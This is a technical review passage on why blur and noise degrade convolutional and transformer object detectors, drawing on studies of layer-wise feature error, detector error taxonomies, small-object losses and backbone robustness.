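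Lagzi's experiment shows that such effects can reverse a conclusion. Lagzi trained a plain network as well as the residual one, both fully connected, and added uniform random noise to the digits. To first order, the plain network always suppresses noise, and it did have the lower noise-to-signal ratio of the two when the noise had a maximum below 0.1. Above 0.1, its ratio climbed quickly. It began to misclassify digits at about 0.1, while the residual network did so only when the noise exceeded 0.5. Neither network was convolutional, and both used smooth sigmoid functions instead of ReLUs. But Tarawneh's amplification and the gains that Maheshwari and colleagues measured may also not hold for larger noise, since both studies used very small perturbations.

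### Blur is not random

None of the layer-by-layer measurements above includes blur, and there are good reasons to think that blur behaves differently. If K stands for the blurring operation, the error in the pixels is

δ_0 = Kx − x

For a given blur kernel, the image completely determines the error that blur introduces. The error is the image's fine detail with its sign reversed, at full strength wherever the blur removes that detail entirely. It therefore consists of edges and texture, which the network has learned to respond to, whereas a random error spreads over all directions, most of which have little effect on the network.

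Suppose the signal entering the 100-dimensional layer lies along the strong direction, and blur removes half of it. The layer triples both the signal and the missing half, so the relative error stays at 0.50. With random noise, the relative error would fall from 0.50 to 0.10. The alignment between layers and signals that makes a trained network resistant to noise therefore doesn't protect it from blur in this case.

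In a real network, blur error could also grow. A later layer that responds only when several fine edges appear together may stop responding when each edge drops to half strength. Arora and colleagues assume that errors look like Gaussian noise, so their explanation for why noise fades doesn't cover such cases.

The large change that Dodge and Karam saw in the last layer may have another cause. They suggest that blur removes textures the network relies on to identify a class. Without visible hairs, a long-haired cat may look more like the soft curls of a poodle than like the other cats in ImageNet. The deep layers would then be responding properly to a picture that now contains different patterns. The relative feature error would be large either way, so it can't show whether the network amplified a small mistake or correctly detected misleading texture.

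Errors caused by noise may also grow, because later layers may respond to false edges as if they were real texture. Averaging over positions removes some of the noise but doesn't restore edges that blur has weakened. Batch normalisation with fixed statistics doesn't correct shifts in channel averages, so these shifts could carry either kind of error into deeper layers.

The missing experiment would be to run blurred and noisy versions of the same COCO images through a detector, with strengths chosen so that both have the same relative error after the first layer, and to record e_l at every later layer. Projecting each error onto v, the direction that changes a chosen class score or box coordinate, would show whether it affects the detection. If blur error held steady or grew while noise error shrank, the usual explanation would need a separate version for each corruption.

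## How do damaged features become missed or misplaced boxes?

An image classifier predicts its label from the last feature map, so damage in the first layers has to pass through the whole backbone before it can affect the label. Detectors with a feature pyramid also use earlier feature maps. ResNet-50 has 49 convolutions in sequence, and the shallowest map in RetinaNet's pyramid comes after 22 of them. Faster R-CNN's pyramid usually starts after 10. Some of the early damage therefore reaches the detection head whether or not errors grow in the deeper layers.

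A detector also has more ways to fail. It has to find the object, give it the right class with a high enough score and place the box accurately. It must then keep that box when it removes duplicates, and it must not report objects that aren't there.

### The short path through the pyramid

Because the pyramid adds deeper maps to shallower ones, errors in both end up in the sum. Suppose the shallow and deep parts are equally strong and unrelated to each other, with a relative error of 0.9 in the shallow part and 0.3 in the deep part. The relative error of the sum is then

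√(0.9² + 0.3²) / √2 = 0.67

Even if the deeper layers removed all of their own error, the result would still be 0.64, so good noise suppression in those layers can't repair this map by itself.

Small objects depend most on the shallowest map, because two-stage detectors usually pick a pyramid level by the size of the proposed box. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback RoI Features Improve Aerial Object Detection*, give the usual rule as

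level = ⌊1 + log₂(√(w·h) / 56)⌋

where w and h are the box's width and height in pixels, the brackets mean rounding down, and a result outside the pyramid goes to the nearest level. Any box smaller than 112 by 112 pixels gets level 1, the shallowest. If the detector first enlarges a photograph by a factor of 1.67, that includes every object up to 67 pixels across in the original.

Ren and colleagues built Flex, an add-on that lets a two-stage detector mix the levels instead of using only one. After a first round of detection, Flex estimates a weight for each level from the feature maps of the whole image. It combines these with weights based on each box's size and first class scores, then classifies the box again from the mixture. They trained it on aerial photographs from DOTA using only ordinary detection losses, which don't explicitly reward a response to blur.

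They then blurred the photographs by averaging over squares of increasing width and recorded the image-based weights:

| Width of the averaging square (pixels) | First level, all images | Last level, all images | First level, selected tenth | Last level, selected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | 0.829 | 1.181 | 1.148 | 0.990 |
| 5 | 0.818 | 1.186 | 1.096 | 1.017 |
| 9 | 0.797 | 1.205 | 0.991 | 1.077 |
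| 21 | 0.777 | 1.222 | 0.849 | 1.169 |

So Flex learned to rely less on the first level and more on the last when images are blurred, as we would expect if blur damages shallow features more. Across all images the shift is small, with the first level's weight falling by 6% and the last level's rising by 4%. In the tenth of images selected for their high first-level weights, the changes are 26% and 18%. Ren and colleagues attribute this larger shift to the better quality of these images, since extra blur changes a poor image less. But almost any disturbance would tend to lower weights that were selected for being high.

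The practical gain was also small. On COCO, blurring the images by averaging over a 15-pixel square cut the AP of Faster R-CNN from 37.7 to 24.6. With Flex, AP fell from 38.0 to 25.7, so the loss shrank by only 0.8 of 13.1 points. The response to image quality may not account for most of that improvement. On DOTA, mixing the levels with fixed weights raised a detector's mean AP from 66.9 to 69.1, class-based weights raised it to 69.9, and image-based weights added the last 0.4 points. Reweighting doesn't restore lost detail to any level, and the short path could still carry serious damage, but the experiment gives no reason to think that relying on the wrong level causes most of the loss.

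### Where a detector loses an object

In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) traced each missed object in Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet back to the step that caused the miss. They distinguish five mechanisms behind these false negatives.

A proposal failure occurs when no candidate box overlaps the object well enough, typically with an IoU of at least 0.5. In Faster R-CNN, a region proposal network gives every anchor an objectness score, adjusts its box and passes on the best 1,000. An object can drop out because blur lowers its score, or because noise creates false candidates that outrank it. RetinaNet treats every anchor as a proposal. A 640 × 480 photograph has 163,206 anchors after the usual enlargement, so RetinaNet rarely lacks a box in the right place.

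In a regressor failure, a proposal overlaps the object well enough, but the head then moves or stretches the box so far that the overlap becomes too small.

Two of the mechanisms concern the class scores of well-placed boxes. In what Miller and colleagues call an interclass classification failure, a wrong class scores above the minimum and the right one doesn't, as when the detector labels a blurred cat a dog. In a background classification failure, no class reaches the minimum, so the detector misses the cat.

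The last mechanism is classifier calibration. Suppose an object is 100 pixels wide, and two predicted boxes have the right size but sit too far right, box A by 10 pixels and box B by 40. Their IoUs with the object are 0.82 and 0.43, and their IoU with each other is 0.54. On the clean image, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.60, so non-maximum suppression keeps A and deletes B. If blur lowers A's score to 0.55 and leaves B's unchanged, non-maximum suppression keeps B and deletes A, even though A fits the object better.

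Miller and colleagues ran their analysis on COCO, ExDark (7,363 low-light photographs), and images collected by robots. The mechanisms differed considerably between the benchmark and robot images. Comparing these datasets can't isolate the effect of noise or blur, because a dark street in ExDark differs from a COCO photograph in much more than noise.

The mechanisms also don't identify the layer where the damage began. Miller and colleagues leave the backbone out of their list because it neither locates nor classifies objects. A weak edge signal in the first layer and a badly trained head could both cause a background classification failure.

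### Sorting errors from the output alone

*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) sorts a detector's errors from only the predicted and true boxes. It uses two IoU thresholds, 0.5 for a correct box and 0.1 for any meaningful overlap.

| Error type | Definition |
|---|---|
| Classification | The box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class |
| Localisation | The box has an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of the right class |
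| Both | The box has an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of another class |
| Duplicate | The box would be correct, but a higher-scoring box already matches the object |
| Background | The box has an IoU of at most 0.1 with every object |
| Missed object | No box matches the object, and no classification or localisation error accounts for it |

The importance of an error type is the AP that a detector would gain without it:

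ΔAP = AP after fixing that error − original AP

To fix a localisation error, the program moves the predicted box onto the true one. Bolya and colleagues fix each type of error separately, starting from the original detections each time. Older tools fix the types one after another, which gives too much weight to whichever type they fix last, because each newly found object raises AP by more once the false alarms are gone.

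A localisation error in TIDE can come from the detector's scores rather than its box coordinates. In the suppression example, the scores caused the error, but TIDE counts it as a localisation error because the surviving box B has an IoU of 0.43 with the object. Miller and colleagues found that most of the localisation errors TIDE counted came from the classification part of the detector.

Bolya and colleagues demonstrated TIDE with seven models on four standard datasets, including COCO. Results like these describe a detector's ordinary mistakes. Identifying the mistakes that blur or noise adds requires comparing the detector's results on the same images with and without the corruption.

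### When a lower score matters

Most applications use only detections above a fixed confidence threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and noise lowers a car's score from 0.62 to 0.41, the car disappears from the output, even if its box hasn't moved.

A drop in scores may not change AP, because AP depends on the order of the detections, not on the scores themselves. Suppose a test set has two cars, and the detector finds one with a score of 0.90 and the other with 0.62, plus one false alarm at 0.35. AP is 1. If the second car's score falls to 0.41, it still ranks above the false alarm and AP stays at 1, but at a score threshold of 0.5 the detector now finds only one of the two cars. If the false alarm had scored 0.45 instead, it would rank above the second car, and AP would fall to 0.83.

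If a corruption cut every confidence score by a third, AP would not change, but a detector with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would lose every object that scored below 0.75 on the clean image.

### When a small shift matters

The box's position can also go wrong. If a square box has the right size but sits too far right and too low by a fraction r of its width, then

IoU = (1 − r)² / (2 − (1 − r)²)

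A shift of 4 pixels on both axes gives an IoU of 0.62 for a 32-pixel box and 0.88 for a 128-pixel box. The small box passes three of the ten COCO IoU thresholds, and the large one passes eight. The IoU drops below 0.5 when the shift on each axis exceeds about 18% of the box's side length, which is about 6 pixels for the small box and 23 for the large one.

Small objects suffer more when the error has a roughly fixed size in pixels, like the uncertainty in the position of a blurred edge, but not when the error scales with the anchor. The head predicts shifts relative to the anchor's size, so an error of 0.125 in both the horizontal and vertical shifts moves a 32-pixel box by 4 pixels in each direction and a 128-pixel box by 16. The IoU is 0.62 in both cases.

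### Blur mostly adds missed objects

Borji (2020), in *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors*, measured error types on COCO images blurred with an 11 × 11 Gaussian kernel. The analysis corrects errors one class at a time, in a fixed order, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. It first removes false alarms that barely overlap any object of their class. It then moves misplaced boxes onto their objects, removes duplicates and adds the missing objects.

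FCOS, an anchor-free, one-stage convolutional detector, is the only model with results for both clean and blurred COCO images. The table shows how much each step raised its AP50.

| Step | Clean images | Blurred images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP50 before any fix | 62.6 | 33.7 | −28.9 |
| Remove false alarms | +7.0 | +9.4 | +2.4 |
| Correct misplaced boxes | +11.2 | +13.7 | +2.5 |
| Remove duplicates | +4.6 | +8.5 | +3.9 |
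| Add missed objects | +14.6 | +34.7 | +20.1 |

Missed objects account for 20.1 of the 28.9 points lost to blur, or about 70%. Borji adds them last, so their share is probably inflated, for the reason Bolya and colleagues give. But Borji used the same order for clean and blurred images, so the increase is more informative than either value alone. Missed objects also include some that the detector found but misclassified. If it labels a cat as a dog, the class-by-class analysis records a false alarm for "dog" and a miss for "cat".

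AP at different IoU thresholds also suggests that blur makes detectors miss objects more than it makes them misplace boxes. The four detectors that Borji tested on blurred images kept 51–57% of their AP50 and 47–54% of their stricter COCO AP, so most of the loss was already present at the loosest threshold. Yue (2023), in *An Empirical Study to Repair Deep Object Detectors*, also found larger relative losses at stricter thresholds. That study compared 48 detectors on COCO but averaged the 15 standard corruptions at severity 3, so blur and noise account for only part of the result.

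### False detections in noise

Borji's breakdown of error types covers Gaussian blur but not noise. A separate experiment in the same paper tested whether noise around an object produces false detections. Borji placed single COCO objects on a blank white background or on white noise and counted all the boxes each detector produced.

| Detector | Boxes on white | Boxes on noise | Increase | AP on white | AP on noise |
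|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 209,094 | 214,769 | 3% | 31.1 | 31.8 |
| RetinaNet | 1,029,369 | 1,540,733 | 50% | 33.1 | 32.7 |
| FCOS | 1,302,592 | 2,320,184 | 78% | 34.5 | 34.2 |
| SSD512 | 2,236,791 | 3,570,051 | 60% | 27.4 | 26.0 |

There were only 36,781 real objects. The one-stage detectors produced far more boxes on noise, which fits the earlier calculation that noise creates false edges in flat regions. Faster R-CNN may have avoided this because it keeps a limited number of proposals.

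AP hardly changed, so most of the extra boxes must have ranked below the correct ones. A sensible confidence threshold would probably remove many of them. But the objects stayed free of noise. If noise also covered the objects and lowered the correct boxes' scores, the same false boxes could outrank more of them.

### Found or not, in place or not

In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested detectors under conditions closer to how people use them. They tested three detectors that search drone photographs for missing people: Faster R-CNN, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, the transformer detector from the earlier COCO tests. For each detector, they chose the confidence threshold that worked best on clean validation images and kept it fixed for every corrupted test. Alongside AP50, they report recall at that threshold, which is the share of people found.

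Of the nine corruptions tested, motion blur and low light are relevant here. The low-light corruption darkens the image, shifts its colours slightly towards blue and adds shot noise and electronic noise, so it doesn't test noise alone. The table gives the results at severities 1, 2 and 3 for SARD, a set of drone photographs of actors posing as lost or injured people.

| Detector and threshold | Measure | Clean | Motion blur | Low light |
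|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, 0.96 | Recall | 0.88 | 0.77 / 0.57 / 0.40 | 0.42 / 0.08 / 0.00 |
| | AP50 | 0.90 | 0.82 / 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.14 / 0.00 |
| RT-DETR, 0.60 | Recall | 0.89 | 0.78 / 0.49 / 0.33 | 0.26 / 0.01 / 0.00 |
| | AP50 | 0.93 | 0.87 / 0.63 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.05 / 0.00 |
| YOLOv11, 0.30 | Recall | 0.89 | 0.79 / 0.61 / 0.48 | 0.18 / 0.01 / 0.00 |
| | AP50 | 0.93 | 0.87 / 0.74 / 0.63 | 0.25 / 0.02 / 0.00 |

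AP50 can't be higher than the share of people the detector finds when boxes of every score are counted, because precision is never above 1. Under the strongest motion blur, YOLOv11 must therefore have produced an acceptable box for at least about 63% of the people, but only 48% had one above the threshold. At least 15% of the people were missing from the output only because their boxes scored too low. On clean images, the same calculation gives at least 4%.

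A lower threshold wouldn't have helped in the darkest images, where all three detectors found nobody and AP50 was at most 0.001. The SARD-trained YOLOv11 did almost as badly on 300 real night drone photographs, finding 2 of 759 people. Vinaykumar and Kamasani note that these photographs showed city scenes unlike those in SARD and that there was no matching daytime test, so darkness may not be the only cause.

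Vinaykumar and Kamasani also measured whether the boxes moved. For every person that a detector found in both the clean and the corrupted image, they calculated the IoU between the two predicted boxes. On SARD, across all corruptions and severities, YOLOv11's average IoU ranged from 0.98 down to 0.78, while its recall ranged from 0.89 down to 0. The other two detectors behaved similarly. They conclude that detections mostly disappear and that few drift off the person. Missed detections are more dangerous for an operator, who sees no boxes both when the detector misses everyone and when nobody is there.

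However, the measure makes drift look rarer than it is. A person counts as found only if the box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. If drift lowers the IoU below 0.5, the person counts as lost and the box is left out of the stability measurement. Counting boxes with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 separately, as TIDE does, would distinguish drifted boxes from missing ones. The search also covers only people, so it can't measure confusion between classes.

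### Why small objects suffer most

Borji reports AP separately for small objects (less than 32 × 32 pixels in area) and large ones (more than 96 × 96). Under the same Gaussian blur as before, the four detectors scored as follows:

| Detector | Small: clean → blurred | Share kept | Large: clean → blurred | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 21.5 → 3.8 | 18% | 46.6 → 31.5 | 68% |
| RetinaNet | 23.5 → 5.1 | 22% | 52.6 → 39.0 | 74% |
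| FCOS | 26.5 → 5.3 | 20% | 54.5 → 37.4 | 69% |
| SSD512 | 11.8 → 2.0 | 17% | 44.7 → 30.9 | 69% |

Small objects kept about 20% of their AP, and large ones about 70%. The gap is narrower in AP points. Faster R-CNN lost 17.7 points on small objects and 15.1 on large ones, and SSD512 lost more on large objects because its AP on small ones was only 11.8 to begin with.

Yue found the same tendency across the 15 corruptions, with smaller objects losing a larger share of their AP. An exception was DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone, a transformer detector that lost more on large objects than the other models did. Yue also found 114 images on which all seven detectors in a smaller group did worse under every corruption. These images averaged 16 objects each, compared with about 7 across COCO. The selection rule explains part of this difference, because any drop in AP counted as a failure and an image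 with more objects has more chances to lose one.

The same blur removes more of the detail in a small object than in a large one, so a detector without the pyramid's short path would also struggle with small objects. The size effect therefore does not show that the short path is responsible, even though small objects depend on the shallowest map.

The drone tests show that motion blur does more harm when it is long relative to the people being detected. Vinaykumar and Kamasani scaled the length of their blur to the image size, so at severity 3 it was 16 pixels in SARD but 100 pixels in HERIDAL, whose wilderness photographs are much larger. Most people in both sets were between 32 and 96 pixels in size. The detectors still found 33–48% of the people in SARD, but at most 0.3% in HERIDAL. The scenes differ too, so blur length may not explain the whole gap.

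Scaling the blur to each object's size could separate the two explanations, because a 20-pixel car and a 200-pixel car would then lose the same proportion of their detail. If small cars still lost more AP, the cause would have to be in the detector, such as its reliance on shallow feature maps.

### Which box is right under motion blur?

With motion blur, it isn't always clear where the correct box should be. Suppose a car w pixels long moves d pixels during the exposure. The true box could cover its position at the start, the middle or the end of the exposure, or the whole streak. For motion along the car's length, the IoUs between these boxes are

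start and end: (w − d) / (w + d)

middle and whole streak: w / (w + d)

If a 100-pixel-wide car moves 50 pixels sideways during the exposure, the boxes for its start and end positions have an IoU of 0.33. The box around the whole streak has an IoU of 0.67 with the box for the middle position, which passes four of the ten COCO thresholds. A detector that outlines the visible streak could lose more than half of its credit for this car if the labelling convention is to box the middle position.

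Synthetic tests usually keep the box from the sharp image. Vinaykumar and Kamasani do this too, reasoning that the original boxes remain valid because the corruption changes only the picture's appearance. That is questionable for the strongest blur in HERIDAL. If a person 64 pixels wide leaves a streak 164 pixels long, a box around the streak has an IoU of 0.39 with the original box. The scoring program would count a miss and a false alarm, even though the detector had found the person.

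The mildest blur in HERIDAL is 36 pixels long. A box around the same person's streak would have an IoU of 0.64 and count as correct, yet the detectors found only 0.3–11% of the people, compared with 75–79% in the sharp images. Ambiguity about where to draw the box can't explain most of that loss, but it may explain why the few remaining boxes changed. For the 34 people YOLOv11 still found, the average IoU between the clean and blurred predictions was 0.62, close to what we would expect if the detector had stretched its boxes to cover the streaks.

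## Which layers does the loss of accuracy come from?

A large feature error can leave a prediction unchanged while a smaller one changes it, as in the earlier example of the cat and dog scores. Measuring the error in each layer therefore doesn't show which errors lower the detector's accuracy. A more direct test is to change part of the network and measure how much accuracy is recovered.

### Restoring one filter at a time

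*DeepCorrect* (Borkar and Karam, 2017) ran this kind of test on two convolutional image classifiers, AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, and ResNet-18. The test images had Gaussian blur with a width of 1 to 6 pixels or Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 100 grey levels. AlexNet labelled 56.9% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, but averaged 23.1% on blurred ones and 23.8% on noisy ones. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 69.1% to an average of 38.4% with blur and 32.6% with noise.

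For each filter, the test has three steps. It first measures the network's accuracy on corrupted images, p_b. It then runs the same corrupted images again, but replaces the activations of filter j in layer i with the ones that filter produced on the clean versions. All the other filters in that layer keep their corrupted activations, and the later layers compute their outputs from the mixture. Finally, it measures the new accuracy, p_swp(i, j). The gain is the filter's correction priority:

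τ(i, j) = p_swp(i, j) − p_b

Borkar and Karam calculated this for every convolutional filter, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each class. They ranked the filters within each layer and restored the top 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% together. Restoring half the filters in any one layer of AlexNet recovered much of the lost accuracy. They plot the gains without giving exact values, and report similar results for ResNet-18.

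The first layer of AlexNet has 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels. Blur most harmed mainly edge filters tuned to a particular angle and frequency, most of which ignored colour. This fits the earlier calculations, in which blur weakened fine edges but left broad patches of colour almost intact. Noise harmed a mixture of edge filters and colour-specific blob filters. It may affect colour filters because many of them subtract one colour channel from another. The three channels of a photograph are usually similar, so the subtraction leaves a weak signal, while independent noise in the channels adds up.

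The exact ranking of filters is probably less reliable than the broad pattern, because a different sample of photographs could easily reorder filters with similar priorities. If AlexNet's 34-point loss from blur were divided equally among the 96 first-layer filters, each would account for about 0.35 points, or 18 of every 5,000 predictions. If it were divided among the third layer's 384 filters, each would account for only about 4 predictions.

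Filters also work in combination, which a test of single filters can miss. Suppose a later filter detects corners by adding a vertical-edge activation u and a horizontal-edge activation v:

corner = ReLU(u + v − 1.5)

On the clean image, u and v are both 1 and the corner activation is 0.5. Blur lowers both to 0.4, and the corner activation drops to 0. Restoring only u gives 1 + 0.4 − 1.5 = −0.1, so the activation stays at 0, and restoring only v has the same result. Both filters therefore get a priority of zero, even though restoring them together would return the activation to 0.5. If a later filter instead takes the larger of u and v, restoring either one recovers the full loss, so the two gains add up to twice the actual loss.

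### Why the test doesn't find the origin

Replacing a late layer's activations with clean ones also undoes damage that began earlier. In a network like AlexNet, each layer receives its input only from the layer before it, so replacing all the activations of either the first or the last convolutional layer gives exactly the clean prediction. Full recovery at a layer therefore shows only that the damage passes through that layer, as it does through every other.

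Partial repairs have a similar problem. If we halve the error in every activation of one layer, and the later layers respond roughly linearly, the error in the final scores is also halved, whichever layer we chose. This would hold even if every layer had a gain well above 1, because halving an error before it grows has the same effect as halving it afterwards. So restoring half the filters can help more in one layer than in another even if the damage didn't begin there. The important damage may be concentrated in fewer of that layer's filters, or the later layers may respond non-linearly.

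The test would be more informative on a detector with a feature pyramid. One could give the pyramid a clean copy of the deepest map and leave the shallower maps corrupted. The gain in AP would measure how much damage reaches the detection head through the deep map. To measure the damage that arrives through the short path, one could instead give the pyramid a clean copy of only the shallowest map and still compute the deeper maps from the corrupted image. Unlike in AlexNet, neither swap would repair all the damage.

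### Repairs without the clean image

The swap is only a diagnostic tool, because a camera in use doesn't supply a clean version of each picture. Borkar and Karam also trained small correction units to repair the activations. Each unit is a stack of four convolutional layers placed after the most affected filters of one layer. They trained the units on clean and corrupted images and kept the classifier's original weights fixed.

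Correcting 75% of the filters in AlexNet's first two convolutional layers and 50% in the other three raised accuracy from 23.1% to 50.7% on blurred images and from 23.8% to 50.9% on noisy ones. The units that correct the filters have 2.8 million trainable weights, compared with 61 million in the original network.

Some of this gain could come just from adding layers to the network. To check, Borkar and Karam trained units on the least affected filters instead. Units on the most affected half of a layer did better than those on the least affected half, and better even than those on the least affected 75%, so the ranking does identify filters that matter more.

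The advantage of choosing the right filters was largest in AlexNet's first, second and fifth convolutional layers, which is some evidence that the problem isn't confined to the early layers. But the main model corrects all five layers at once, so its accuracy doesn't show how much each layer contributes.

### Better backbones help more than better heads

Comparing whole parts of a network avoids some of these problems. Michaelis and colleagues tested convolutional detectors on COCO, and several differ from the basic Faster R-CNN mainly in one part. The last two columns show how many points each change added on clean and corrupted images.

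| Detector | Clean AP | mPC | rPC | Clean gain | Corrupted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% | – | – |
| Backbone: ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 54.2% | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Backbone: ResNeXt-101, 32 groups | 40.1 | 22.3 | 55.5% | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Backbone: ResNeXt-101, 64 groups | 41.3 | 23.4 | 56.6% | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Backbone: ResNet-50 with deformable convolutions | 40.0 | 22.4 | 56.1% | 3.7 | 4.2 |
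| Head: Cascade R-CNN | 40.4 | 20.1 | 49.7% | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Head: Cascade Mask R-CNN | 41.2 | 20.7 | 50.2% | 4.9 | 2.5 |

The gains from better backbones carried over to corrupted images in full, while only about half of the gains from better heads did. (Cascade Mask R-CNN also learns from object outlines, so its head isn't the only difference.)

As the second section explained, a detector can get a higher rPC just by having a higher clean AP. But Cascade R-CNN scores 40.4 on clean images and 20.1 under corruption, while Faster R-CNN with the smaller ResNeXt scores 40.1 and 22.3. Clean accuracy can't explain Faster R-CNN's 2.2-point lead under corruption, because it is slightly worse on clean images.

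Cascade R-CNN's better head added 1.9 points under corruption, so Michaelis and colleagues' conclusion that a better head cannot extract more information from badly damaged backbone features is a little too strong. A more cautious reading is that a better head uses more of the information the backbone preserves, but corruption leaves less of it to use.

The backbone comparison also suggests that the middle and late layers can limit the loss of accuracy, even if the damage begins earlier. ResNet-101 has the same first convolution as ResNet-50, and all its extra layers are in the third of four stages. Deformable convolutions, which adjust the positions where a filter samples its input, replace ordinary ones only in the last three stages. Both changes raised rPC by 4 to 6 percentage points without changing the design of the first layers. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the middle and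 late layers, because each backbone was trained separately and the first layers may have learned different weights.

The case is weaker for blur, because blur was the exception to the pattern of similar gains on clean and corrupted images. The averages above therefore describe the other 11 corruptions better than the four blurs. Blur may be an exception because a stronger backbone gets some of its advantage on clean images from fine texture, which blur removes.

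Their best model, Hybrid Task Cascade, combines a strong backbone with a better head and additional training data. It scored 9.3 points higher than Faster R-CNN on the larger ResNeXt, both on clean images and on corrupted ones. That is more than we would expect from a better head alone, but we can't separate the effect of the head from that of the data, so this comparison doesn't settle the question either.

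### Open-vocabulary detectors

Tests of newer detectors show a similar result for the backbone. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) tested more than 40 versions of six open-vocabulary detectors, which search for objects named in a text prompt instead of a fixed list of classes. Some have convolutional backbones such as ResNet-50, and others have transformer backbones, including several sizes of Swin Transformer (Swin-T, Swin-B and Swin-L) and the larger EVA-02.

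In the study, "noise" means any degradation. The three main tests are pixelation, motion blur and atmospheric turbulence, which distorts an image the way hot air above a road does. The table gives the share of their COCO AP on clean images that some of the detectors kept.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | Pixelation | Turbulence | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLEE | ResNet-50 | 53.7 | 50% | 27% | 58% |
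| GLEE | Swin-L | 60.3 | 70% | 53% | 71% |
| GLEE | EVA-02 | 61.7 | 84% | 51% | 73% |
| MM-Grounding-DINO | Swin-T | 50.6 | 58% | 38% | 64% |
| MM-Grounding-DINO | Swin-L | 53.0 | 71% | 54% | 73% |
| GLIP | Swin-T | 46.6 | 56% | 39% | 63% |
| GLIP | Swin-L | 51.2 | 67% | 51% | 70% |

The three detectors with Swin-L kept similar shares of their AP, although they differ in design and training. The two with Swin-T also kept similar shares, but smaller ones. MM-Grounding-DINO with Swin-L has almost the same clean AP as GLEE with ResNet-50, but it kept 71% under pixelation while GLEE kept 50%, so clean accuracy doesn't explain this difference. Pathak and colleagues conclude that the backbone largely determines robustness, and that training data and the other parts of the detector contribute little.

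The paper's results suggest that training can matter as well. After its first stage of training, GLEE with Swin-L had a clean AP of 44.0 and kept 82% of it under pixelation. After the third stage, its clean AP was 60.3 and it kept 70%. RegionCLIP with ResNet-50 kept 35% before extra training on clean COCO images and 55% afterward. The results support the importance of the backbone, but they don't show that the effect comes from its architecture rather than its learned weights.

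To compare layers, Pathak and colleagues recorded features at four depths in each of three models. They took features after transformer blocks 2, 4, 10 and 12 in GLIP with Swin-T, and after blocks 2, 4, 22 and 24 in MM-Grounding-DINO with Swin-L and GLEE with EVA-02. They then projected the features of clean and heavily pixelated images into two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep similar points close together.

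The groups of clean and pixelated images overlapped much less at the two shallow depths than at the two deeper ones. Pathak and colleagues take this as evidence that shallow layers are more vulnerable. They also made the maps for motion blur and turbulence, but not for Gaussian noise. All the layers they examined belong to transformers, and the test has no numerical score.

The overlap between the clean and corrupted groups also gives little information about individual images. If a corruption made every cat look like a dog to the network, and every dog like a cat, the groups would overlap perfectly but every label would be wrong. The groups could also be far apart in a shallow layer because of a uniform change in contrast that later layers correct. A large separation in the shallow layers is therefore consistent with most of the accuracy loss arising there, but doesn't prove it.

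Pathak and colleagues also tried to repair the features. They froze GLIP with Swin-T and added a small grid of trainable values to the feature maps at every layer of the backbone, along with an attention module that combines information from different layers. They trained these additions on the driving images of BDD100k. AP on Foggy Cityscapes rose from 21.4 to 28.2, slightly more than the 26.9 they got by retraining the whole detector, which involves training 96 times as many weights.

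That is an impressive result for such a small addition, but it doesn't test whether the shallow layers cause the loss of accuracy. The grid goes into the deep layers too, and the paper doesn't compare a shallow-only version with a deep-only one. The added values are also the same for every image, so by themselves they can offset an average shift in the features but can't remove random noise or restore a missing edge. Some of the improvement may come from training on street scenes.

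### A first layer that barely changes?

*PISA* (He, Yang and Wang, 2026) seems to contradict the finding about shallow layers. It takes the first convolution and batch normalisation from a ResNet-50 trained as part of CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. It calls the output of these layers "corruption-invariant" and describes the differences between clean and corrupted images as negligible.

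Their evidence is a visual comparison of feature maps and an earlier finding that CLIP's convolutional backbones produce similar features under Gaussian noise. They don't report a relative feature error for the layer. A first-layer map can look much the same even when its fine detail has changed a lot, as with Dodge and Karam's cat.

The change we measure in a first layer also depends on which filters we include. In the earlier example of Gaussian noise at severity 2 on the ideal image, the one-row edge filter had a relative feature error of 1.00. A filter that averages nine pixels reduces the same noise to a third and keeps the mean brightness, so its error is about 0.07. A layer with many averaging filters could therefore look almost unaffected even if its edge filters were badly disturbed.

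He and colleagues also leave out the usual normalisation of the input image, which subtracts a typical brightness and divides by a typical spread, because they expect it to amplify the corruption. Subtracting the mean does amplify it by one measure, the relative error in the pixels, as the earlier calculation for the ideal image showed. But the noise doesn't get any stronger compared with the edges and texture. Keeping the mean brightness makes the clean and corrupted features look more alike without making an object easier to see.

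Both papers' descriptions can be accurate, because the papers measure different things. Pathak and colleagues looked at whether groups of images separate after two or more transformer blocks, mainly under pixelation, while He and colleagues looked at whether individual feature maps stay recognisable after a single convolution.

Findings about the deeper layers also seem to conflict. He and colleagues say that a Swin backbone tends to amplify differences between similar inputs, whereas Pathak and colleagues found that the clean and corrupted groups overlap more with depth. Both can be true, because a corrupted image's features can move further from those of its clean version and still end up among those of other clean images.

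PISA's detection results are a better test of what a new front end can do. PISA feeds the CLIP features through a small trained module, which converts them into input for the detector's backbone. It then uses the resulting features as a target while adjusting the detector to each test image. The table shows some of the results on corrupted COCO images for Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, with a Swin-T backbone.

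| Version | AP |
|---|---|
| Original detector | 20.5 |
| New front end, used directly | 21.7 |
| New front end, with adjustment during testing | 22.9 |
| Full method, with further adapters in the backbone | 23.1 |

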